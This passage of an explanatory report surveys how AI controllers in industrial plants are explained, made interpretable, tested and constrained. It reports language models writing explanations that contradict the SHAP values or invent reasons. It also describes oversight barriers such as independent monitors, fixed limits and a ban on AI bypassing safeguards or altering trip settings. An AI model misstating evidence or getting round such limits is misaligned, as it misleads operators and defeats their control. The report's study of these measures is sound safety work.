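An extra degree would open the valve by 0.3 points, and an extra cubic metre an hour by 0.8. These figures are slopes, whereas SHAP divides up the whole difference from a baseline. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that fitting the formula also involves uncertainties. For example, the sampling is random, so two runs on the same case can give somewhat different slopes. In the start-up, nearly all the sampled flows would lie outside the operating domain too, so LIME would accurately describe the shape of the function where that shape has no basis.

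A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the second row of the table shows that if the reactor's flow had been 60 instead of 10, the valve would have been at 60%. The third row shows that a normal temperature would have left the valve even further closed, at 15%. An operator can understand the first of these statements at a glance, and it directs attention to the flow reading.

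It can also be dangerously misleading. The sentence describes what the model would have done with a different number, but not whether that number would be safe in the reactor. An operator who raised the feed to 60 to make the valve open would add reactive material to a vessel that was already overheating. A useful display would have to separate inputs the operator can sensibly change from those that only help diagnose the model.

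### Controllers that act for later rewards

All these methods relate an output to the current inputs. A controller that acts over time may choose an action for its effect minutes or hours later, and an explanation based only on current readings would leave out that purpose. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to favour actions with a high Q-value, which is the total reward predicted from now on, with later rewards counting for less.

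*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated system in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. A learned controller sets the pump voltages to hold the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one can disturb the other. At one point, the level in the first tank moved away from its new target before moving towards it, which anyone watching would reasonably have taken for a fault.

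SHAP showed that the voltage of the first pump depended mainly on the error in the second tank. That is a clue, but it does not explain why a temporary error in the first tank was worth accepting. For that, Kim and colleagues used reward decomposition, which splits the reward into parts with a meaning, such as the error in each tank. The Q-value of an action a in a situation s then splits in the same way:

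Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a)

They also split it by time, and found that the controller first reduced the error in the second tank and then brought both levels to their targets. They then simulated the opposite pump movements. The first level stopped drifting at once, but the second drifted more and control became worse overall, so the surprising movement was right.

The same idea can be used to compare an action with the one an operator expected. Suppose a learned controller opens a cooling valve further when the operator would have left it alone. In this example, all rewards are negative because they count costs.

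| Part of the reward | Open further | Leave alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature margin | −2 | −9 | +7 |
| Product quality | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| Energy use | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| **Total** | **−11** | **−14** | **+3** |

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the right-hand column a reward difference explanation. It also describes a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps just enough of the advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the temperature margin alone is enough, because 7 is more than 1 + 3. The operator could read that opening the valve sacrifices some energy and quality but protects the temperature margin, and could dispute that judgement.

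In the approach that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, the designer splits the reward into parts before training starts. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses a design that learns a separate Q-function for each part. Other researchers first proposed that design to make learning more efficient. Kim and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the reward code of a finished controller, then ran a simulator forward to see which rewards would follow. This requires a simulator but no retraining. All of these methods produce predictions, so in a condition that the training or the simulator left out, the predicted temperature margin may be as baseless as the action it explains.

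An engineer deciding whether to approve a controller needs an overview more than an account of one action. Policy summaries provide one by showing the controller's behaviour in a small selection of situations. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects situations by importance, which *From Actions to Words* (2025) defines as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over all available actions. If the best action in some situation has a value of −11 and the worst −60, its importance is 49. In quiet running, where the values might lie between −3 and −5, it is only 2. The program watches simulated runs, keeps the most important situations and shows each with the moments around it. A variant also replaces near-duplicates, so that the summary covers a wider range.

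*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that such summaries have helped people understand what a controller can do. But it also reports that controllers of very different overall ability can look alike if they behave similarly in the important situations. Because the situations come from simulations, a start-up that nobody simulated won't appear in the summary, however important it is.

### Controllers that plan ahead

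Model predictive control, the usual method in advanced process control, plans explicitly. At each step it uses a model of the process to predict the next few minutes or hours, and calculates the series of moves that best meets its objectives while keeping within the limits. It carries out only the first move, then measures again and recalculates. Because it acts on predictions, the current readings may not explain what it does. For example, a greenhouse controller may start cooling at 22 °C, well below its limit of 25 °C, because strong sunshine in the forecast would otherwise push the temperature to 28 °C.

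Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, developed a method for explaining such moves. It combines three sources of evidence:

- A knowledge graph records how the process works. Each arrow has a sign, so solar radiation leads to temperature with a plus and ventilation leads to temperature with a minus. Following the arrows back from a limit gives the possible physical causes.
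- Constraint multipliers come from the controller's own calculation. The multiplier of a limit shows how much the cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser. It is above zero only when the plan presses against that limit, so a large one marks a limit that shapes the decision.
- Causal discovery looks for delayed effects in about three months of records. A statistical procedure called PCMCI tests which earlier changes still help to predict an action once the other variables have been taken into account. In the greenhouse, it linked heating to the outdoor temperature two hours before.

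The program then checks five possible reasons in a fixed order: safety limits, a lack of workable alternatives, the prevention of a future violation, cost savings and a match with past patterns. It accepts the first reason that has enough support. To test a safety limit, it removes the limit and solves the control problem again. If the controller would then have acted differently and crossed the limit, the program counts the limit as a cause of the action.

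One test question asked why the heating came on at 05:30 on a cold morning. The explanation from LIME was that the current and outdoor temperatures were low. The explanation from the new method was that the greenhouse would otherwise have cooled to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its minimum of 18 °C. The second explanation is plainly more useful, but it is slightly wrong because it calls 18 °C a safety limit. Naagarajan and colleagues give 14 °C as the greenhouse's hard safety limit and 18 °C as only the bottom of its comfort range, a difference that an operator short of heating fuel might need to know.

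Naagarajan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated greenhouse with real weather data, on energy data from a building, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how closely its meaning and facts matched reference answers from people.

| Application | Hierarchical Causal Abduction | LIME | Advantage over LIME | After tuning |
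|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.478 | 0.311 | 54% | – |
| Building | 0.394 | 0.225 | 75% | 0.894 |
| Chemical plant | 0.406 | 0.356 | 14% | 0.880 |

The advantage was smallest in the chemical plant, the application closest to safety-critical industry. The score there rose slightly, to 0.415, when the researchers left out causal discovery. The choice between the two methods made far less difference than tuning, for each application, how large a multiplier must be before a limit counts as active. An explanation method this sensitive to a threshold would need careful checking at every plant that installed it.

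Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists also rated the explanations, giving averages of 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness. They agreed little about accuracy. These ratings don't measure how a plant operator would have responded during a shift.

The method sometimes presents a preventive action as a reaction to current conditions, which is the error it was meant to prevent. Naagarajan and colleagues report error rates as high as 45% in the greenhouse and 30% in the chemical plant. They particularly blame rare events, such as a cold snap that comes once a month, because these leave too few records for causal discovery. The test of removing a limit has a related weakness, because it uses the controller's own model of the process. If the plant no longer behaves like that model, the explanation can accurately describe the controller's plan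 even though the plan is wrong.

The method also needs full access to the control problem and its limits, which a purely learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi doesn't have in that form. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) offer an alternative for any controller that engineers can run on test inputs. Their program records the controller's outputs over a chosen range of situations and fits a set of if-then rules to them. It can then use the rules to control a simulated process and adjust them until the process moves as it did under the original controller.

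For a cart balancing a pole, according to the rules, the pole's speed of rotation mostly determines the direction of the push, and its angle adjusts the strength. On a small robot avoiding obstacles, the rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the learned controller turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME's linear formulas. The rules left at least a fifth of the variation unexplained, and an operator reading them can't tell which decisions they fail to explain. Yin and colleagues used only simulated users.

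### Putting the reasons into words

Few operators want a table of Shapley values during a process upset. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring* notes that using a SHAP chart to decide whether to replace a tool takes expertise that many machine shops lack. Developers have therefore begun to use language models to write the explanation.

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, explained the output of an optimiser that recommends the pressure and roll speed for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. In one example, with figures altered for confidentiality, the optimiser lowered the recommended pressure from 125 to 122 bar. The Shapley values were measured from the previous operating point, so they explained the change itself. A coarser product target accounted for −3.5 bar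 and a coarser feed for +0.5 bar. The language model GPT-5 then wrote that the operator had asked for less throughput and a slightly coarser product, so the machine did not need to crush as hard.

Kernel SHAP's speed had been an obstacle, as it took about six minutes per explanation because it had to solve the optimisation problem again for every sample. Darm and colleagues calculated directly how the best settings shift when an input changes slightly, which cut the time to about eight seconds with nearly identical results. But their method works only when the recommended settings don't reach an operating limit, and in a safety-critical process, the recommendations near a limit most need explaining.

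In informal feedback, two process engineers and a specialist in the machine found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. One could not understand the section on SHAP values. The researchers put a one-sentence summary first, rounded the numbers and removed the raw Shapley values. These changes made the text easier to read but left readers with no figures to check the wording against.

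A language model can also let operators ask their own questions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a system that explains the predictive control of heating and ventilation and answers follow-up questions. In TalkToAgent, a language model chooses the explanation method that suits the question, so operators don't need to know what a Shapley value or a Q-value is. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 97.5% of 90 test questions, such as why a pump had not run more conservatively. Kim and colleagues judged the resulting explanations themselves and did not test them with operators.

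The language model may change the explanation while rewording it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this on predictions about people, such as whether a student would pass a course. The most common error was a "plausible falsehood", a reasonable-sounding statement that contradicts the SHAP values. Some language models put the factor one would normally expect first, whatever its actual rank. Others invented a reason. In a third of the student cases, the three most important factors all favoured passing although the prediction was unfavourable, and two of the models then presented favourable factors as risks. More expensive models made fewer errors.

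Engineers have many such expectations about reactors, for example that cooling depends mainly on temperature. A language model that reproduced this expectation could write that the valve moved "in response to the reactor temperature", when the temperature had contributed +7.5 points and the flow −37.5. The sentence would sound right to an operator, but it would leave out the flow's contribution, which was the only clue to the mistake.

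Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the text and another extracts its claims about each input. A program compares those claims with the SHAP table and returns any mismatch for correction. This protects the ranks, signs and values, but it can't correct a misleading SHAP table.

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, gives the language model an even narrower role. Conventional detectors classify an unusual reading as coming from the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, and the language model only puts their result into words. Its text is automatically checked against six rules before the operator sees it. Among other things, the text must state the cause the detectors identified, use only numbers found in the evidence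 and recommend a check that fits the cause. If the text breaks a rule or the language model fails to respond, the operator gets a standard template.

Four language models produced 1,300 explanations of 260 synthetic incidents, and 1,296 passed the rule-based checks. An explanation could pass with little content. The smallest model answered in a quarter of a second, but it quoted a measurement from the evidence in only 14% of its explanations and mostly restated the definition of the cause. The largest model quoted a measurement in 65% but took about 15 seconds. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The rules had missed errors of meaning, such as describing growing noise as a steady bias.

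He also asked the language models to find the cause. Given the detectors' evidence but not their verdict, the models were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. These were older models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. But it supports leaving the diagnosis to the detectors and using the language model only to word the explanation when a plant runs such a model on its own computers.

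The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents. In those cases every accepted text stated the wrong cause in fluent language, because the rules required it to repeat the detectors' decision. A template would have given the same wrong cause, but it is not known whether operators would have doubted the template sooner.

The experiments on Hierarchical Causal Abduction give more mixed evidence about what the wording adds. Naagarajan and colleagues compared a fixed template with several language models on 67 greenhouse cases, and concluded that correctness depended on the evidence, not on which one produced the text. But the first cause listed was correct in 90% of cases with GPT-4o and 71% with the template. Among the first three causes, 61% were correct with GPT-4o and 89% with the template. The better choice would therefore depend on whether operators read only the first cause, which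 favors GPT-4o, or the whole list, which favors the template.

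## The case for using only models that people can read

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals add an explanation to a model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that when the stakes are high, developers should instead build a readable model from the start, so that it needs no separate explanation.

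In her view, an added explanation is a second model that imitates the first. The two must differ somewhere, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

An imitation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose an alarm model responds to a pump's vibration, and its imitation uses the motor current, which usually rises with the vibration. The two would raise nearly the same alarms, but a technician who relied on the imitation's explanation would check the motor instead of the bearings. Rudin gives the example of a program that predicts from age and past offences whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in her American data, so an imitation could give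 race as the reason even though the program never used it.

This part of the argument applies well to LIME, whose short formula is a stand-in for the model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which come from running the model itself and are therefore true statements about it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals partly because people often have to combine an output with facts that the model never received, such as the unreacted material in the reactor, and people can't see how to do this with an opaque model.

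Rudin argues that opaque models are not necessarily more accurate than readable ones, though developers usually accept them because they expect better accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences did about equally well on data from one Florida county. Long lists of inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

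She therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be. Both versions would allow an opaque model that performs better. To justify a complete ban on opaque models, one must also assume that being able to read a model is worth any resulting loss of accuracy.

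Kolonin and Dvortsevoy (2026), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation*, argue that the models used in heating networks, power supply and other critical infrastructure must themselves be readable, so that experts can audit the whole model before anyone installs it. They don't accept an explanation on the operator's screen as a substitute, because it covers only one decision that the system has already made.

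### The main kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first matching rule decides. Older programs build decision trees one question at a time without revisiting earlier choices, and according to Rudin they may use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer ones search for the model that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

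With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reports that such programs now find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets. But *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that rule-based models tend to be unstable. A plant that retrained its model on slightly different data could get quite different rules, which its operators would then have to learn.

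An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Separate curves can't fully reproduce the cooling model. In normal running the valve is at 50%. The high temperature alone adds 10 points and the low flow alone subtracts 35, which would leave the valve at 25%, but the cooling model sets it to 20%. The 5-point difference comes from the two inputs acting together. Explainable boosting machines, a popular kind of additive model, therefore add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps. The curves don't show their uncertainty, so a curve can look as reliable at a flow of 10, where there are no records, as at 60. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that estimating this uncertainty normally takes heavy computation.

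Fuzzy rules use words such as "low" and "normal" that can apply partly. If a flow of 45 counts as half low and half normal, and the rules set the valve to 20% for low flow and 50% for normal flow, the output is 35%. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to estimate how many flights a simulated jet engine has left. A single set covering 13 sensors at three levels each would need 3^13, or about 1.6 million, rules. The paper instead estimates the health of each component from the sensors, then the remaining life from the health of the components, which takes 411 rules.

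Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. For the cooling valve, it might find

opening = 8 + 0.7 × F + (T − 150) × (F + 40) / 150

This gives 50% in normal running and 20% at the start-up readings, as the original model does. An engineer can see from it that, at any temperature above 150 °C, less flow means less cooling.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

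### Turning a trained controller into a tree

Developers don't have to give up reinforcement learning to get a readable controller. They can train a neural network first and then distil it, which means training a simpler model to copy its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER:

1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record each situation with the action the network chose.
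2. Give each situation a weight equal to the value of following the network minus the value of the worst available action.
3. Draw a sample of the records according to these weights and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree control the simulator. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided. Record what the network would have done in each, and add these records to the collection.
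5. Repeat the weighting, fitting and running many times, and keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The weights make the tree most accurate where mistakes do the most harm. They work like the importance scores that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose situations for a summary. A situation that scores 49 is about 25 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 2. To get a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points), while an earlier method without these weights needed 7,967.

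A similar procedure, applied to the cooling model over the whole range of the flow meter, might produce this tree:

| Feed flow | Temperature | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | Any | 20% |
| 45 or more | Below 155 °C | 50% |
| 45 or more | 155 °C or more | 60% |

The tree responds less smoothly than the original model. At 150 °C, when the flow rises from 44 to 46, the original opens the valve from about 39% to 40%, but the tree jumps from 20% to 50%. If the flow wavered around 45, the valve would keep swinging. The tree also copies only the original's actions, not the predicted rewards that could show why an action's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

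Distillation can also introduce new faults. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that searches for counterexamples then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, and proved that the new tree never loses.

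Rudin's objection to using a second model to imitate the first applies when a network controls the plant and the operator sees only a tree distilled from it. It does not apply when the tree itself controls the plant, because its branches are then the real reasons for each action.

### What a reviewer can find by reading

A reviewer who reads the first row of the cooling tree can see that below a flow of 45 the valve stays at 20%, whether the reactor is at 165 °C or 200 °C. A process engineer who asked when the flow could be low while the reactor is hot would think of start-up. The developers could then add a rule at the top that hands control to the operator below a flow of 40, before the plant has run with the model. With the original network, somebody would have had to think of testing start-up without seeing that row.

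Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, distilled a neural network controller into an additive model that people could read and review. The controller adjusts the output of an offshore wind farm to help balance the Belgian grid, where the price of a surplus or shortfall is settled every 15 minutes. In the additive model, they found a term that made a farm tend to produce still more if it had produced more than its schedule so far. That made sense if the surplus came from the controller's own strategy. But the surplus could also come from a wrong wind forecast, and then the farm would continue in the same direction whatever the grid needed. They replaced the term with one designed to respond only when the controller was deliberately holding back output.

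Other features are visible but hard to understand. The wind farm's price curve dips sharply between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, where the controller cuts output more than it does at even lower prices. Bruninx and colleagues found in the data that the final price was more likely to be negative in this range. They suspect that other companies' controllers react only at lower prices, so the dip would come from the market and not from the model.

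Reading a model also can't reveal what it leaves out. The cooling tree has no row for unreacted material, and only a reviewer who already knows that this material matters will notice the gap. The rows also don't show that the original training records stopped at a flow of 40. If the reactor had a new catalyst, every row would look as reasonable as before. A reviewer can ask about start-up only because a branch happens to point to it, and some overlooked conditions have no such branch.

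### Whether readability costs accuracy

*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as contentious. The wind farm study tests it fairly directly, because every controller ran in a simulator on the same six months of real data.

| Controller | Average cost per megawatt and settlement period | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No control | €3.22 | – |
| Price threshold, common in industry | €1.47 | 54% |
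| Decision tree with three levels | €0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model after expert review | €0.58 | 82% |
| Full additive model | €0.36 | 89% |
| Original neural network | €0.21 | 93% |

The reviewed model achieves most of the saving and easily beats the usual rule, but its remaining cost is nearly three times the network's. Part of that gap comes from the review, which cut the model from 15 terms to seven. Rudin's proposed rule would permit the network, since no readable model matched it.

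For jet engines, Henry and colleagues report a typical error of 11.5 flights, against 8.2 for the most comparable neural network, though the comparison is rough because the studies prepared their data differently. They also made a cleaner comparison within their own model. When they let the training for remaining life reshape the layer that represents damage to each component, the error on one set of engines fell from 8.1 to 6.8 flights. But the numbers in that layer then no longer represented damage, so engineers could not have used them to decide which part to inspect.

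*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) replies directly to Rudin. Its opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable additive model. The paper concludes that using an accurate opaque model with added explanations loses little of what the readable model would have shown.

Rudin supports her position with the theory that when outcomes are partly random, many different models fit the data about equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. She saw this when her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than a simple weighted sum, and power engineers who could read the sum helped correct the data, which improved the predictions. Under this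 theory, a simple model is less likely to match complicated ones when the inputs almost completely determine the right answer, and a well-instrumented process may be closer to that case than manhole fires are.

Opaque models have also improved since 2018. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, where Rudin expects simple models to do well. Its rating on a standard benchmark is 1,866, against 1,404 for the best boosted decision trees, a gap that corresponds to winning more than nine in ten comparisons. But a win can be by a tiny margin, so the rating doesn't measure how many errors a plant would avoid. The published rankings also include no small trees or additive models.

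Most of these tests use data similar to the training data, so a plant learns little from them about conditions nobody considered. Henry and colleagues came closer to testing such conditions by leaving one type of fault out of training and then testing the model on it. The error stayed at roughly 10 to 13 flights for most fault types but rose to 19.6 for fan faults, where the model overestimated how many flights the engines had left. No combination of three sensors reliably revealed fan damage during cruise, and readable rules can't make up for measurements that don't distinguish the fault.

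Images and language are the hardest cases for Rudin's view. A rule about a single pixel means nothing, and she accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular bird, and add up the similarities. In 2018 these were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can check whether the matched parts look alike, but a deep network still calculates the similarity. She offers no comparable model for language. A plant that reads gauges by camera could use a network only to extract the readings and a decision tree to act on them, though nobody could trace how the network produced the readings. Bastani and colleagues similarly gave their Pong-playing tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the picture.

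### How large a readable model can grow

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. VIPER's trees range from well below that limit to far above it.

| Task | Nodes | End points | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
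| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each end point would finish the Pong tree in a working day and the robot's in about two weeks, but might still not understand how the branches fit together. Following a single decision is much easier, because in a balanced tree nine questions are enough to reach any of 385 end points, and 13 are enough for 4,879. An operator can therefore read the reasons for one action even if the tree is too large for anyone to audit as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction about VIPER's deep trees. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not produce the smallest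 tree for a given level of performance.

Dividing a model into parts is another way to keep it readable. Kolonin and Dvortsevoy use finite-state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the possible moves between them. They took 2,106 hourly records of 55 signals from a town's heating and hot water system and reduced each signal to two or three levels. All the signals together produced 1,968 different states, so nearly every hour had its own. After they sorted the signals into eight related groups, no group had more than 135 states. But a fault that spreads from one group to another may not be visible in either. They also have not yet built working predictive models from these states or tested them in a plant.

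Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees for a different reason. They wanted controllers that software could check, and a tree of several hundred nodes is small enough to check this way even if no person will ever read all of it.

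## The case for predicting and limiting behaviour without explaining it

Software can check a controller that no person will ever read in full, so some engineers conclude that nobody needs to know why an AI system chose an action, provided that they can establish what it might do, keep it within limits and step in when it goes wrong. Plants already treat human operators in much the same way. Nobody can inspect an operator's reasoning, and the operator's own account of it may be mistaken, so companies train and examine operators, restrict what they can change and install shutdowns in case they make an error.

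### Why reasons may be unnecessary

Christian Agrell directs the AI research programme at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In a 2026 opinion article for Digi.no, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that can withstand AI failures"), he argues that engineers can judge whether a particular use of a model is acceptable without understanding every calculation. He says they can test the model under demanding conditions, find the situations in which it fails and work out the consequences. He accepts that engineers can't always explain what happens inside a model, and that it may fail in situations very unlike its training data.

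Agrell gives the example of an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and chooses a course that makes a collision more likely. The ship's other systems then have to detect the error and intervene. The barriers he lists are independent monitoring, fixed limits that the AI cannot cross, human review of critical decisions and automatic mechanisms that take over. He offers no data on how well they work with AI. His warning that Norwegian industry could fall behind if it waits for perfect technology is a reason to adopt AI soon, but it isn't evidence that the barriers will hold.

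Alex London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors were justified in using some drugs they couldn't explain because they had evidence that the drugs worked. People expect experts to explain why their advice works. Structural engineers can do so because they know most of the causes that make a bridge stand or fall, but doctors often can't. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies a patient's mood.

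London also described cases in which a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He concluded that regulators should restrict each AI system to tasks for which its accuracy has been tested. He called it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler but less accurate models as a general rule without evidence of a compensating benefit to patients.

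In a well-known case that seems to count against London's view, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Some researchers took this as a reason to prefer a model that let doctors see and correct how it handled asthma. London replied that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needed that care. A plant would make the same mistake if a model predicted few failures in pumps that technicians inspect every day, and the plant then stopped the inspections.

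London's argument applies only partly to industry. He rejected a general demand for explanations in fields where people know little about the causes at work, but chemical engineers know enough about why reactors overheat to recognise a bad explanation. His remedy also relies on testing a system for the task it will perform, but those tests don't cover conditions that nobody considered. Agrell's barriers are meant to cover what testing has missed.

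In medicine, the disagreement is now about how much a system may do by itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Safety engineers set similar limits. *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (Koelemij, 2026) would let AI optimise a process, advise its operators and coordinate its units, but never perform the safety function. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, assumes that every operator, controller, sensor and program will eventually be wrong, so whatever controls the process can't also be its last protection. He would forbid AI to change shutdown logic, alter trip settings (the values that trigger a shutdown) or bypass a safeguard. He thinks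 the decisive risk comes from an AI's authority rather than its capability. Even a program with perfect knowledge of a reactor can't act on it directly unless someone connects it to the valves.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* applies the same rule to mobile robots. AI may choose the route, but the system that stops a 3,000-pound vehicle before it reaches a worker has to follow fixed, checkable logic. It also has to work when the navigation software misreads the scene. Government cybersecurity agencies also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

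The strict rule of keeping all AI out of the safety function is easier to follow in a refinery than on a road. A pressure gauge directly measures the hazard in a vessel, and a shutdown system can compare its reading with a set limit. Telling a pedestrian from a lamp post usually takes a learned model, so a car following the rule would have to stop for both.

### Searching for failures and counting hours

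Finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different test cases. To find failures, a search program runs the system in a simulator and scores how close each run comes to harm. It then changes the conditions to bring the next run closer. For the invented reactor, the score could be the gap between the highest temperature in a run and a limit of 180 °C.

| Run | Feed flow | Unreacted material at the start | Highest temperature | Gap to the limit |
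|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | None | 152 °C | 28 °C |
| 2 | 60 | 100 kg | 159 °C | 21 °C |
| 3 | 30 | 100 kg | 168 °C | 12 °C |
| 4 | 10 | 200 kg | 191 °C | −11 °C |

The program keeps each change that narrows the gap, and the fourth run breaks the limit. The search finds this failure without anyone having to think of a start-up or know how the cooling model calculates its output. However, people had to allow the search to go below a flow of 40 and include unreacted material in the simulator.

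This kind of search deliberately targets bad conditions, so the share of runs that fail doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the choice of test cases can affect measured accuracy. His hypothetical program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its share of the population. Test results for a plant would have to be weighted by how often each operating condition occurs, which is impossible for conditions that nobody has considered.

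Even with representative tests, a low failure rate takes a very long time to prove. If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing no failure in N hours is

e^(−λN)

The probability of running for N hours without a failure falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/N per hour. After N failure-free hours, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. For functions that act continuously, each safety integrity level sets a ceiling on dangerous failures per hour. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the failure-free hours each ceiling would require.

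| Level | Dangerous failures an hour, at most | Failure-free hours | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

The Yokkaichi column ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover. By this measure, that shows only that takeovers happen less often than about once in 280 hours. Four years without a dangerous failure would lower the upper bound on the rate of such failures to about 8.6 in 100,000 hours, still nearly nine times the SIL 1 ceiling. Each new version of the model also restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change makes no difference. The column may still be safe, but its record can't establish such a low failure rate, and the plant relies on separate alarms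 and interlocks for protection.

Testers can gather evidence far faster for a function that acts only on demand, such as a simple emergency shutdown, than for a controller that acts all the time. Ladkin puts the number of successful demands required at 30 for SIL 1 and 30,000 for SIL 4. At one simulated demand a minute, 30,000 would take about three weeks. This difference supports the strict rule about safety functions.

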